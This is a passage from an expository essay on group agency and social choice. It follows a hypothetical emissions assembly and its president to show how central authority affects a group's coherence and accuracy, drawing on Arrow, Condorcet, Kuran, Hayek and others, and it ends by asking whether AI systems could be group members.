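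Such a robot has no fixed goal, in the sense that how much it values one outcome relative to another depends on what it has seen. Before it sees the cake, it scores half a cake for each person at 20 and a whole cake for Alice at 15. After it sees that the cake is red, it scores the whole cake for Alice at 27 and the split at 20, even though the colour is no evidence of how much either person enjoys cake. An ordinary agent changes its plans only when it learns more about which actions will achieve its existing goals.

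In another sense, the robot never changes, because it follows a single policy that its principals approved at the start. Critch and Russell prove that this policy is also the best one for an imaginary decision-maker who believes that a weighted coin toss has placed her in one of two worlds. In one world, Alice's beliefs are correct and only Alice's utility matters, and in the other the same is true of Bob. This decision-maker has a single set of probabilities and one unchanging utility function, but her utility for a divided or undivided cake depends on which world she is in. The robot thus uses the solution that Mongin considered, in which utilities vary with the state. Whether it counts as a rational agent depends on whether the standard for rational agency permits such utilities.

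The robot also acts on the kind of agreement that Gilboa and colleagues reject. If it served the two duellists and weighted them equally, the duel would score 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, and the robot would let them fight. A group that pooled Alice's and Bob's beliefs and added their utilities would always split the cake, because splitting it gives a total utility of 40, while giving it all to one person gives 30. The bet therefore lowers total utility by 10 whatever the colour, although both people expect to gain from it.

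Which policy is better depends on its purpose. Two rival states deciding whether to share a powerful AI system will each judge the contract by their own beliefs, and they are more likely to sign one that looks good to both. Critch hoped that such contracts would help prevent an arms race. A legislator who wants people's lives to go well has less reason to approve the bet, since she knows that at least one party to it is badly mistaken.

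The contract may also be hard to keep. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, and he would rather break the agreement and demand half. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after the robot has settled their bets. They also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs from the start and still don't want to revise their own, an assumption they call critical. If Alice and Bob disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, they would do better to share it before signing.

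An emissions assembly that adopted such a rule would give more weight to the interests of governments whose scientists had forecast well. A country that trusted poor forecasters could lose nearly all its influence within a few years, even on questions unrelated to the forecasts, and no matter how badly its people suffered from floods. An observer who inferred the assembly's goals from its early decisions would then mispredict its later ones, unless she also knew the rule and each government's forecasting record.

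## What a central authority does to a group's coherence

According to several theorems about preferences and beliefs, a group can be fully coherent only if a single member's attitudes settle everything. Suppose the emissions assembly tries to stop contradicting itself by electing a president, Marta, and giving her the final say. How much more coherent the assembly becomes depends on what she controls.

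Marta might control only the final decision. Members would still argue, but she would set the assembly's official forecast, target and limit. She might also control what members do, so that officials issued the permits she ordered and inspectors visited the factories she chose. Or she might control what members believe and want, through training, propaganda or careful recruitment, so that they reached her conclusions without orders.

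| Marta controls | What becomes coherent | What can stay incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| The final decision | The assembly's official judgments and preferences | What officials do about them |
| What members do | Permits, inspections and public statements, as far as her orders reach | Members' beliefs and wants, and so their conduct wherever she has given no order |
| What members believe and want | Members' conduct even without orders | Anything on which Marta contradicts herself |

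These powers don't always go together. A judge who sits alone decides the verdict but doesn't control the bailiffs, and a prison governor controls much of what inmates do but little of what they want.

### A ruler who agrees with herself

As Dietrich and List define it, a formal dictatorship copies the judgments of one fixed member, *d*:

F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = J_d

The group's judgments are the same as *d*'s, so they are consistent whenever hers are. If Judge A is the dictator in the contract case, the court finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant did not breach it, and that he is not liable. These findings are consistent, even though two of the three judges think he did breach it.

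The same reasoning covers the other standards. If Marta ranks the limits transitively, obeys the rules of probability, updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility, so does the assembly. Nobody gains power from the timing of a vote, because the assembly reaches the same judgments whether it copies Marta's before the news and revises them as she does, or copies them afterward. Nobody gains by lying, because Marta already gets her own answer to every question and the other members can't change it. The rule also satisfies the Pareto condition, because Marta prefers whatever all the members prefer.

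Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that a group has a mind of its own. In the theorems, dictatorship also concerns only the final decision, not whether anyone obeys it.

### How much power each standard requires

Arrow's theorem implies that a group has a dictator if its preferences must be complete and transitive and meet the theorem's other conditions. But full transitivity may be too much to require. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014) discusses the philosopher Frederic Schick's proposal that rational indifference need not be transitive. A delegate might be indifferent between limits of 20 and 25 billion tonnes, and between 25 and 30, but still prefer 20 to 30. Her preferences are quasi-transitive, meaning that strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be.

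Gibbard, who worked out his proof in 1969, found the new dilemma as embarrassing as Arrow's. Under the remaining conditions, the rule must be what he calls a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of a single deputy to block decisions in the old Polish parliament. In such an oligarchy, exactly one set of members decides between any two options when its members agree, and the group is indifferent when they disagree.

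In the committee of three, for example, Ines ranks the limits 20, 30, 40; Jonas ranks them 30, 40, 20; and Karim ranks them 40, 20, 30. If Ines and Jonas are the oligarchs, the committee prefers 30 to 40 because both do. It is indifferent between 20 and 30, and between 20 and 40, because they disagree. Karim's views make no difference. The committee's indifference isn't transitive, since 20 ties with both 30 and 40, yet 30 beats 40.

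Arrow's proof requires full transitivity to reduce a pair of oligarchs to a single dictator. Under quasi-transitivity, the committee can prefer 30 to 40 and be indifferent between 40 and 20 without having to prefer 30 to 20. So neither oligarch has to prevail over the other, and each keeps a veto.

A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. At the other extreme, a rule that treats everyone alike makes every member an oligarch, so the group is indifferent between any two options that two members rank in opposite order. An assembly of a hundred people would therefore rate nearly all limits equally good.

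Acyclicity, a still weaker standard, forbids only cycles of strict preference. If a group prefers 20 to 30 and 30 to 40, but is indifferent between 20 and 40, its preferences are acyclic but not quasi-transitive. The group can still choose 20, because it prefers no other limit to 20.

The committee could guarantee acyclic preferences by using majority voting for most pairs but requiring unanimity to rank either 20 or 40 above the other. With the rankings above, majorities prefer 20 to 30 and 30 to 40, but Ines blocks the preference for 40 over 20 that would complete the cycle. The rule also prevents cycles under other rankings. This cycle would require all three members to prefer 40 to 20 while one majority preferred 20 to 30 and another preferred 30 to 40. But any two majorities on a committee of three share a member, who would prefer 20 to 30 and 30 to 40, and therefore 20 to 40. The same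 argument rules out the cycle in the opposite direction.

This committee has no dictator or oligarchy, but each member holds a veto over one of the three pairs. Blair and Pollak (1982) studied such vetoes in acyclic rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions of universal domain, independence and Pareto. They proved that if there are more options than members, some member must be able to veto at least a certain number of the pairwise choices. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that some member can veto approaches 100%. Roughly, more options create more possible circles, and the rule needs vetoes to break them.

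| Standard for the group's preferences | Example that just meets it | Who must have power |
|---|---|---|
| Full transitivity | 20 beats 30, 30 beats 40, 20 beats 40 | A dictator |
| Quasi-transitivity | 20 ties with 25, 25 ties with 30, 20 beats 30 | An oligarchy whose members hold vetoes |
| Acyclicity | 20 beats 30, 30 beats 40, 20 ties with 40 | Someone with vetoes over many pairs, if options outnumber members |

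A veto gives much less power than control, because someone who can block every change may still be unable to bring one about. A group with many vetoes is therefore more likely to stall than to follow one member's will. The results also apply only to rules that must handle every profile of rankings and that ignore how strongly members care. The five members with single-peaked preferences had coherent majority preferences without a dictator or a veto. An assembly that wants coherence should look for a solution of that kind before accepting Marta's authority.

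### One voice for a multitude

A group under a dictator lacks what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a common preference, one that combines all the members' tastes and values. So it is doubtful that the assembly under Marta has beliefs or desires of its own.

List and Pettit contrast their theory of group agents with one they associate with the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. As Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, describes it, Hobbes's theory is that people form a group agent by authorizing a privileged few to speak and act for all of them. List and Pettit call this a "redundant realism". Applied to Marta, their argument is roughly this:

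1. Anyone who knows what Marta thinks and wants already knows what the assembly officially thinks and wants.
2. The assembly's attitudes therefore explain nothing that Marta's attitudes and the members' willingness to obey do not.
3. So there is no need to suppose that the assembly is a further agent. Marta acts through its members, much as a driver acts through a crane.

Under Marta, the assembly's judgment is always the judgment of at least one member. In the company whose employees considered giving up a pay rise, by contrast, voting on the premises committed it to a sacrifice that every employee opposed. Rovane rejects much of List and Pettit's theory, but she also treats dictatorship as an exception. *Group Agency and Individualism* (Rovane, 2014) describes political action as characteristically a group activity, "with the exception of one-person dictatorships".

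Hobbes need not have minded the charge. In *Leviathan* (1651), he located a people's unity in its representative, not in the people themselves. Each person agrees with the others to treat the sovereign's acts as his own, so when the sovereign signs a treaty, they all have to honour it. On a modest reading, this lets people speak of the commonwealth as acting and gives them new rights and duties, but it creates no collective mind. A private citizen who promised that the assembly would honour its permits would commit nobody else. Authorization therefore allows Marta to commit others, which her beliefs and desires alone could not do, even if it adds no new beliefs or desires.

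Hobbes also allowed the sovereign to be an assembly that decides by majority. Such an assembly's votes can contradict one another, as the three judges' votes did. Pettit counts authorizing a voice and constructing one as separate elements of group agency, and a people ruled by an assembly needs both.

The comparison with a crane also has a weakness, because Marta's inspectors, unlike a crane, have plans of their own. They decide which factory records to believe and whether to turn up for work. Schmid (2009), in *Plural Action*, objects to the view that leaders own what a group does together, because it seems to bypass the agency of the other participants.

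### Painters who don't care about the house

*Massively Shared Agency*, by the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (2011), gives those participants a larger role. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to follow with a fresh coat. Halfway through, Charlie announces that he is quitting. Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will get his money anyway.

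Baker evidently intended only to do what Abel told him and never intended that he and Charlie should paint the house. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, the two will have intentionally painted the house together. Shapiro calls participants like Baker alienated and thinks every large organization has some. Bratman's account of interlocking plans would exclude them because it requires each participant to intend the joint activity.

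Shapiro replaces this requirement with a shared plan. Someone must have designed the plan, at least in part, so that the members could do the job by following it. In a large group, most members must accept the plan, which means doing their own part and letting the others do theirs. The members must also resolve their conflicts peacefully and openly, and all this must be common knowledge.

Authority is one way to resolve the conflicts. In its simplest form, a captain has authority over a sailor if three things are true:

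- The captain intends the sailor to adopt her orders as part of his plans and to revise any plans that conflict with them.
- The sailor intends to do so.
- Both intentions are common knowledge.

A sailor who has submitted in this way and then ignores an order without good reason acts against his own intention, even if the captain is a fool and the sailor should never have submitted. Shapiro adds that such authority doesn't give anyone a moral reason to obey, since a gang of bank robbers can also have a captain.

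On this account, the assembly's members can act together under Marta even if many of them don't care about the climate. The account answers Schmid's objection, because the painting is Baker's and Charlie's action as well as Abel's. But it doesn't settle whether the three form an agent with beliefs and goals, since Baker and Charlie need not have an opinion on whether the house needed painting. Pettit's distinction between joint action and group agency still applies, and List and Pettit can still say that the goal is only Abel's.

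### Orders on the way down

Baker and Charlie follow their orders, but Shapiro expects large groups to include members who are "apathetic, lazy, misguided, rebellious, heroic, evil or on the take". He therefore requires only that most participants accept the plan, and he doesn't count the others among those who act together. A group with such members can still meet his definition, but a few unfaithful subordinates can ruin its coherence.

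Suppose Marta sets the limit at 30 billion tonnes. The head of the permit office hopes for a job in the power industry and issues permits for 33 billion. The chief inspector thinks the limit is far too loose and fines firms as if it were 27 billion. Firms now pay fines for emissions that their permits allow. The assembly is working against itself even though Marta's judgments are consistent.

Honest subordinates change orders too, because they have to work out what Marta meant. Shapiro points out that people in authority may have only a vague or confused idea of what they are ordering. If each of five levels in an organization independently has a 90% chance of passing on an order correctly, all five will do so only 59% of the time. Marta could appoint people to check each level, but they would have their own aims and make their own mistakes.

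Organizations reduce the guesswork with formal signs and rules of interpretation. In one of Shapiro's examples, a bank manager's "Approved" stamp on a loan application takes effect whatever the manager had in mind. The stamp works because it binds the bank even if he picked up the wrong form, but this also weakens his control. As an organization relies more on such rules, its conduct becomes more predictable but less accurately described as an extension of the ruler's will.

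### Rulers who contradict themselves or leave

A group ruled by a dictator is consistent only if the dictator is. Marta might tell scientists that a limit of 30 billion tonnes is unsafe and tell power companies that it is safe. In a majority vote, other members might outvote a confused colleague, but if Marta rules alone, her confusion becomes the group's policy. If Rovane is right that even one person's rational unity takes effort, appointing a ruler only shifts the problem of unity to that person.

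If members have submitted to Marta personally, her authority ends when she leaves, and their work stops until they agree on a successor. Shapiro presents offices as the remedy. Members commit in advance to obey whoever meets certain conditions, such as winning an election. They can also agree to keep following past orders until a new office-holder repeals them.

Even if each ruler is consistent, a series of rulers may not be. Suppose the court in the contract case has only one judge at a time, and earlier findings stand. Judge A rules that the contract was valid, then retires. Judge B, who has always thought the contract was invalid, takes over and finds that the defendant did what the contract forbade. She must now decide whether he is liable, and her own answer is no. If she rules that way, the court contradicts itself, even though each judge was consistent and had full control while in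 office. The simulated countries that took their goals from a new random dictator at each draw similarly lacked continuity.

Judge B could instead accept her predecessor's finding that there was a contract and hold the defendant liable. The court's verdict would then be one that neither judge ever agreed with, since both think he is not liable, Judge A because there was no breach and Judge B because there was no contract.

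The court example is a good reply to the charge that a centralized group is never more than an extension of its ruler, because no single ruler's attitudes explain the court's judgment. List and Pettit could welcome the example, since a court that binds its judges to earlier findings is no longer a dictatorship in the formal sense. The court's coherence comes from that rule, and a ruler who was free to ignore it would have more control over the court but make it less coherent.

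### Pay, fear and shared goals

Marta can reward people who obey her and punish those who don't, or she can try to make them want what she wants. Incentives make obedience serve the aims members already have, so what members do depends largely on the terms. Abel pays Baker for scraping, so Baker doesn't care whether Charlie quits. If Abel paid only for a finished house, Baker would have reason to persuade Charlie to stay or to do the painting himself. Shapiro notes that Baker would then be committed to painting the house even if he hated Abel.

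Paying members for the group's results works less well when the group is large. Suppose each of 1,000 inspectors will get a $1,000 bonus if emissions stay within the limit, and one inspector's idleness lowers the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point. Being idle costs him an expected $1. Punishment has limits too. If an inspector cares only about expected money and can take a $10,000 bribe with a 5% chance of being caught, a fine will deter him only if it exceeds $200,000. Whoever imposes the fine also needs a reason to be honest.

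Incentives also tend to fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Rovane observes that people who vote the same way often have different reasons, which lead them to vote differently on other occasions. Obedience is similar. One inspector may obey for the salary, another out of fear, and a third because she wants less warming. All three will visit the same factories as long as Marta's orders cover everything. But if a storm cuts them off from headquarters, the first may wait for instructions and the second may go home, while the third keeps inspecting. A group of people like the third is more likely to pass the functional test, which requires it to pursue its goals across a wide range of situations.

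A group with a shared goal can still need an authority. Shapiro imagines friends who plan to sail from New York to Nova Scotia and appoint a captain after having trouble on an earlier trip. On that trip, they all wanted to arrive safely but couldn't coordinate during storms. They also lost time deciding whether to stop in Maine, because nobody had a strong preference.

A shared goal does not guarantee obedience either. Suppose Marta and her chief inspector have the same utilities as the delegate who switched from a loose limit to a strict one when she came to think high climate sensitivity more likely. Marta puts the chance of high sensitivity at 20%, so she orders the loose limit. The inspector puts it at 40%, which favours the strict one. Because he shares her goal, he has a reason to enforce a stricter limit than she ordered. To remove this conflict, she would have to change his beliefs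 or make him care more about obeying her than about the climate.

Few rulers have had that much power over other people's minds, though copies of a single AI system might come closer to such agreement. *Group Agency and Individualism* contrasts Rousseau's community, whose citizens direct themselves by following the common will, with Plato's state, where philosopher kings direct most citizens regardless of what those citizens believe. If Marta's training succeeded completely, members would resemble Rousseau's citizens from the outside, because each would reach the official conclusion by her own reasoning. But Marta would have chosen the beliefs and goals they reasoned from. *Hierarchical Agency*, a forum post on AI alignment, calls for a mathematical theory of cases like this, in which a larger agent gains agency at the expense of the smaller agents within it.

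Rovane adds that Rousseau's kind of agreement is plausible only for a community's most basic principles. On more specific questions, citizens who reason separately can't expect to reach the same answer. Marta's followers might all agree that the world must limit warming and still disagree about which power station to close first, so they would need her orders or a vote to settle it.

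## What a central authority does to a group's knowledge

If the emissions assembly simply adopts Marta's judgments, it is right exactly as often as she is, whatever its other members know. How much accuracy it loses depends on how good the members' own judgments are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet, who described the voting cycle, also gave the classic argument for asking many people instead of one. Suppose an odd number of members, *n*, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, such as whether world emissions exceeded the limit last year. Condorcet's jury theorem has two assumptions:

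- Competence: each member has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half.
- Independence: the members' errors are statistically independent.

The majority is right if more than half the members are. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*, the probability of this is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

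According to the theorem, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If each member has a 0.6 probability of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101. In a very large group, the share of members who are right will almost certainly be close to 60%, which is a majority. The members must be competent, because if each has a 0.4 probability of being right, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

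List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* compares majority voting with dictatorship under these assumptions. A dictatorship is only as reliable as the dictator, however large the group is, because it doesn't pool what the members know. If Marta is no better a judge than her colleagues, her rule makes the assembly consistent but reduces its accuracy on each such question from 98% to 60%.

Dietrich and List extend the theorem to many connected questions, whose answers may be numbers (their Theorem 4). The group adopts the median answer to each question. The extension relies on the assumptions that made contradictions rare in large groups: the judges are equally good, their errors are statistically independent and, whatever the facts are, each judge is more likely than not to avoid an overestimate and more likely than not to avoid an underestimate. Under these assumptions, the chance that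 the median is exactly right never falls as an odd-sized group grows, and it approaches 1.

These conditions allow each member to be wrong most of the time. Suppose 101 members estimate last year's emissions to the nearest billion tonnes, and each has a 20% chance of being exactly right, a 40% chance of being too low and a 40% chance of being too high. The median is wrong only if at least 51 members are too low or at least 51 are too high, so it is exactly right about 96% of the time. Dietrich and List add that even if members differ in ability, the median of a very large group is almost certain to be right as long as they are competent on average.

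### When everyone relies on the same evidence

The assumption that members err independently is hard to defend, because one misleading report can mislead everyone who reads it. Dietrich and List call such an influence a common cause, and they include every common cause in their description of the situation, along with the facts. If the description is full enough, it is plausible that the members' remaining errors are independent. It is not plausible that the members are competent in every situation, because some situations contain misleading evidence.

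Dietrich and List therefore require only that members tend to be competent. A member's chance of avoiding an overestimate can vary with the situation, but for every positive ε, it must be at least as likely to equal ½ + ε as ½ − ε. The same must hold for the chance of avoiding an underestimate. Under this assumption, larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below 100% unless the members are competent in every situation (Theorem 5).

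Suppose the assembly's members all rely on one satellite. Four years out of five, it works well, and each member has a 60% chance of being right. In the fifth year it is faulty, and the chance falls to 40%. A single member is then right 56% of the time overall and a majority of 101 about 79% of the time, but adding more members can't raise this above 80%. The assembly needs a second source of evidence to get past that limit.

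### Copying a leader

A leader whom others copy is also a common cause of their votes. Suppose Marta announces her opinion before a vote but doesn't vote herself. She is right 60% of the time, like everyone else. Each of the 101 voting members copies her with probability 0.3 and otherwise judges independently.

1. If Marta is right, each member votes correctly with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the majority is almost certain to be right.
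2. If Marta is wrong, those who copy her are wrong too, so each member votes correctly with a probability of only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The majority is then right about 5% of the time.
3. Marta is right with a probability of 0.6, so the majority is right with a probability of about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62.

Copying has reduced the majority's accuracy from 98% to 62%, hardly better than Marta's own. Each member is still right 60% of the time (0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.60), so checking the members' records one by one would not reveal the problem.

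The damage depends on how often members copy. If the copying rate is *c* and Marta is wrong, each member is right with a probability of (1 − c) × 0.6. This is below one half when:

c > 1 − 0.5/0.6 = 1/6

Above a copying rate of one sixth, members are therefore more likely to be wrong than right when Marta is wrong. If members judging for themselves are right with probability *p*, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2*p*), so better judges can copy more before this happens. When *p* is 0.75, the threshold is one third.

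| Members | Majority right, no copying | Copying rate 10% | Copying rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 91% | 62% |
| Very many | almost 100% | almost 100% | about 60% |

At a rate of 10%, a large enough group can still outvote Marta's mistakes. At 30%, extra members help at first but eventually do harm, because they make it more certain that the majority will follow her. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5, because these members don't tend to be competent in the required sense. Their chance of being right is 42% in two situations out of five and never 58%.

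### An experiment with networks of forty

In the calculation, everyone copies at the same fixed rate. To study how people actually respond to one another, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked online volunteers to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of candies in a jar, or the percentage of people in a photograph wearing hats. Volunteers earned more money for more accurate answers.

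The researchers ran 13 trials, each with two networks of 40 people. In the decentralized network, everyone had four neighbours. In the centralized one, a randomly chosen person was connected to the other 39, who had no other connections. Everyone first answered alone, then saw the average of their neighbours' answers and could revise their own, and then did so once more. Another 320 people in control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The errors below are distances between the group's average and the truth, in standard deviations of people's first answers:

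| Group | Error before revision | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Centralized, central person pulls toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralized, central person pulls away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the decentralized networks, influence improved the group's average in 12 of the 13 trials. People whose first answers were more accurate revised them less, even when Becker and colleagues allowed for how far each person's answer was from the neighbours' average, so the better-informed people pulled the others' answers toward their own. This pull made little difference in the centralized networks, because 39 people saw only the central person's answer. The central people saw the average of everyone else's answers and learned from it, reducing their own error from 0.98 to 0.78.

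Unlike in the jury calculation, people in the decentralized networks influenced one another, so their errors were not independent, but the group's average still improved. Unequal influence may therefore be a greater danger than influence itself. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. But the finding may not hold for every kind of question. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that research on whether influence helps crowds has produced conflicting results, and argues that the effect depends on how people's first estimates are distributed.

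Unlike Marta, the central people also had no power to reward or punish anyone, and the researchers had picked them at random. An assembly might choose its leader for her judgment, but choosing well would have been difficult in this experiment because accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another (the average correlations were 0.04 and 0.03 for the two sets of questions).

### Opinions that members hide

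A ruler's colleagues may also hide what they know because she has power over them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure "preference falsification", and he argues that people conceal their knowledge in the same way.

Suppose 60% of members privately have the right answer, but 30% of those who disagree with Marta vote as if they agreed. If she is right, an expected 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 72% vote correctly, and if she is wrong, 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% do. These are the same figures as for copying, and the majority is again right only about 62% of the time. But here the members keep their private opinions, so a secret ballot would make the majority right 98% of the time again, although it would not help with members who have sincerely adopted Marta's opinion.

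Hidden opinions can also come out suddenly. Suppose ten scientists in the forecasting office all think the official forecast is too low. One will say so whatever the others do. The other nine will speak up only after 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 colleagues, respectively, have done so. The first scientist speaks, nobody follows, and Marta concludes that she has one dissenter. Then one of the two who were waiting for two colleagues becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She speaks, which prompts the next scientist to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. None of them has changed their mind about the forecast. Kuran used such thresholds to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

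He also thought that long concealment does lasting damage. If nobody argues in public that the forecast is too low, new scientists never hear the reasons and may eventually believe the official figure sincerely, so a secret ballot would come too late to correct it.

### Support that might be fear

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the same difficulty from the ruler's side in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), calling it the dictator's dilemma. A dictator needs to know who supports him, but the more power he has over people, the more reason they have to say they support him whether or not they do.

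Bayes' rule shows how fear makes praise uninformative. Suppose half of a leader's officials support her and always applaud her speeches. If only 10% of the others applaud out of fear, the probability that an official who applauds supports her is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If she punishes silence and 90% of the others applaud, the probability drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. More officials now applaud, but she learns almost nothing from it, because the probability was already 50% before anyone applauded.

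In Wintrobe's account, dictators respond by buying loyalty as well as using repression. They give key supporters jobs and privileges that a successor would probably take away. These benefits can give an official a reason to keep Marta in office, but not to tell her that her favourite policy is failing, especially if his privileges depend on that policy.

### Knowledge that never reaches the center

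Even if no one in the assembly were afraid, Marta would still lack a great deal of knowledge. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge changes daily, and most of it is lost when officials compile it into statistics.

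A central authority can waste money by acting on outdated information, as the two firms that share one emissions permit illustrate. Suppose Marta gives the permit to the second firm because, when she collected her figures, the first could stop emitting for $10 and the second for $30. If the first firm's cost has since risen to $40, her decision wastes $10. If the firms could trade, the first would buy the permit from the second for, say, $35, and nobody at headquarters would need to know that its cost had risen.

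Hayek thought prices allow people to act on knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin without hearing about the mine. A central authority could instead ask every firm for its latest costs, and better computers would help it process the answers. But a firm would then have a reason to exaggerate its costs if doing so could get it a permit.

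Hayek's reasoning is a good case for letting firms trade permits, but it doesn't show that the assembly can leave the limit on total emissions to the market. The price of a permit reflects what it costs firms to reduce emissions, not the harm emissions do to people who never buy permits, so someone still has to set the limit.

### Summits and deaths in the Himalayas

*Hierarchical cultural values predict success and fatality in high-stakes teams* (Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) examines the benefits and costs of hierarchy in mountaineering. The research began with an experiment in which expert climbers from 27 countries expected members of a team with a hierarchical culture to coordinate better than members of an egalitarian one, but to share less information and feel less safe speaking up.

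The researchers then analysed records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. The expeditions took place between 1905 and 2012, according to the German broadcaster DW. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical values got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died on the way. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the environment, attitudes to risk, and other features of the expeditions and countries.

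Teams from hierarchical countries had more summits and more deaths, but solo climbers from those countries did not. This is good evidence that something about groups is responsible, rather than greater determination among climbers from those countries. It is less clear that unspoken warnings were the cause, because the records don't show what junior climbers noticed but didn't say. The study also measured the values of a team's home country, not how much authority its leader had, and climbers were not randomly assigned to countries.

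A group may be able to have both coordination and candour under the same leader. In INSEAD's *The power of hierarchy in high-pressure situations*, Galinsky gives the example of surgical teams. The surgeon is in charge, which keeps the team coordinated, but a nurse is responsible for the checklist and has the authority to speak up when someone misses a step.

### When the leader knows more

The jury calculations assigned Marta the same reliability as everyone else. If she is more reliable, her vote should have more weight. List reports that, when members' errors are independent, the ideal weight for a member's vote is proportional to log(r / (1 − r)), where *r* is the member's reliability. If Marta is right 90% of the time and her colleagues are each right 60% of the time, her vote should have log 9 / log 1.5, or about 5.4, times the weight of a colleague's.

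On a committee with five such colleagues, dictatorship is therefore the most accurate rule, and she should get her way even if all five disagree with her. Six colleagues should prevail if they all disagree with her, and in an assembly of a hundred she should be only one influential voice among many. A simple majority vote among about 40 colleagues is as reliable as she is. The assembly must also know how reliable she is, which is hard to find out if nobody dares to record her mistakes.

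A leader can also help if the members are biased. Suppose each of 101 members is right only 40% of the time because they all rely on a misleading forecast, while Marta is still right 60% of the time. If members copy her at a rate of 30%, the majority's accuracy rises from about 2% to 57%, although the same copying made a competent assembly much less accurate. If members know the direction of their bias, they can correct it without a leader. Dietrich and List point out that a group whose members tend to underestimate can adopt one of the higher estimates instead of the median.

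An authority can also improve what members know by dividing the work. Suppose 50 people must judge two premises, and each person has a 0.6 probability of being right about either one. Assigning 25 people to each premise lowers accuracy because fewer people vote on it, but gives each person more time to study it. In List's calculations, the specialists do better than the full group if studying one premise raises their reliability above about 0.64. Marta could assign the topics without having any say in the answers.

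### A shared goal without shared information

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of groups whose members want exactly the same thing. The members of a team, in their sense, share one utility function and the same initial probabilities, but they observe different things and control different actions. Marschak and Radner studied what each member should do with her own information and how valuable it would be to share it.

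Suppose a northern and a southern inspection office must each choose between two pollution tests, A and B. Each office can see which test suits the factories in its region. Either test is equally likely to suit either region, and knowing which suits one region reveals nothing about the other. The team gets 1 point for each office that uses the suitable test, plus a bonus if both use the same test, because their results are then easier to compare. The table gives the team's expected score:

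| Bonus for using the same test | Each office chooses what suits its region | Both always use A | Both report to a center, which chooses for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |

With a small bonus, the center adds nothing, because it would tell each office to do what the office would do anyway. With a bonus of 1.5, it scores a quarter of a point more than the best alternative, because it can have both offices use the same test when their regions differ. With a bonus of 4, the fixed rule "always use A" beats local judgment, although it ignores everything the offices know. Reports to a center raise the score by another half point, so they are worthwhile only if sending them lowers it by less than that.

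The case for a center is therefore strongest when actions must fit together and each depends on information from several places. Even then, the team may not need anyone with power over the others. The offices could call each other and agree to follow the northern office's choice when their regions differ, and they would get the same score as under the center.

The theory also separates the problem of misreporting from the problem of dispersed information. If all the members shared Marta's goal and her initial probabilities, they would have no reason to flatter her, hide bad news or exaggerate their costs, so the problems that Kuran and Wintrobe describe would disappear. Hayek's problem would remain, because an inspector who shares her goal still can't see a factory a thousand miles away. Members would still need to send her reports or act on their own information.

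Marta could try to create such a team by training. Members who shared her goal but still examined the evidence for themselves could correct her mistakes. But if the training also taught them to reach her conclusions, the copying rate would be 100%, and 101 loyal and honest members would be right exactly as often as Marta.

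## What changes when some members are artificial

Marta needed training, pay or fear to make the assembly's members think and act alike. An assembly with AI members could get the same uniformity by copying one of them. The forty AI systems in the emissions assembly may all be copies of a single program, which would affect both how their votes should count and how much information they have. But they may only be equipment that the assembly uses, not members.

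### Member or instrument?

The satellite that measures emissions supplies information for the delegates to interpret, but nobody counts it as a member of the assembly. List similarly thinks that simple AI systems may be best seen as advanced tools. But more capable systems can meet his three conditions for agency, and he suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with people and rules in place of electronic hardware. If so, it is hard to see why an electronic agent couldn't be part of a group agent.

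An agent is a member of a group only if the group's procedure takes in its attitudes in the same way as other members' attitudes. A delegate's dog is an agent, but it doesn't meet this condition. A program that estimates next year's emissions for the delegates to read before they vote is an instrument, however clever it is. It would do a member's job if it formed its own judgment on every question and the rules gave it a vote. The case is less clear if the company that runs the program can change the program's votes with a new instruction. Those votes would then express the company's judgment, and it would be more accurate to call the company the member.

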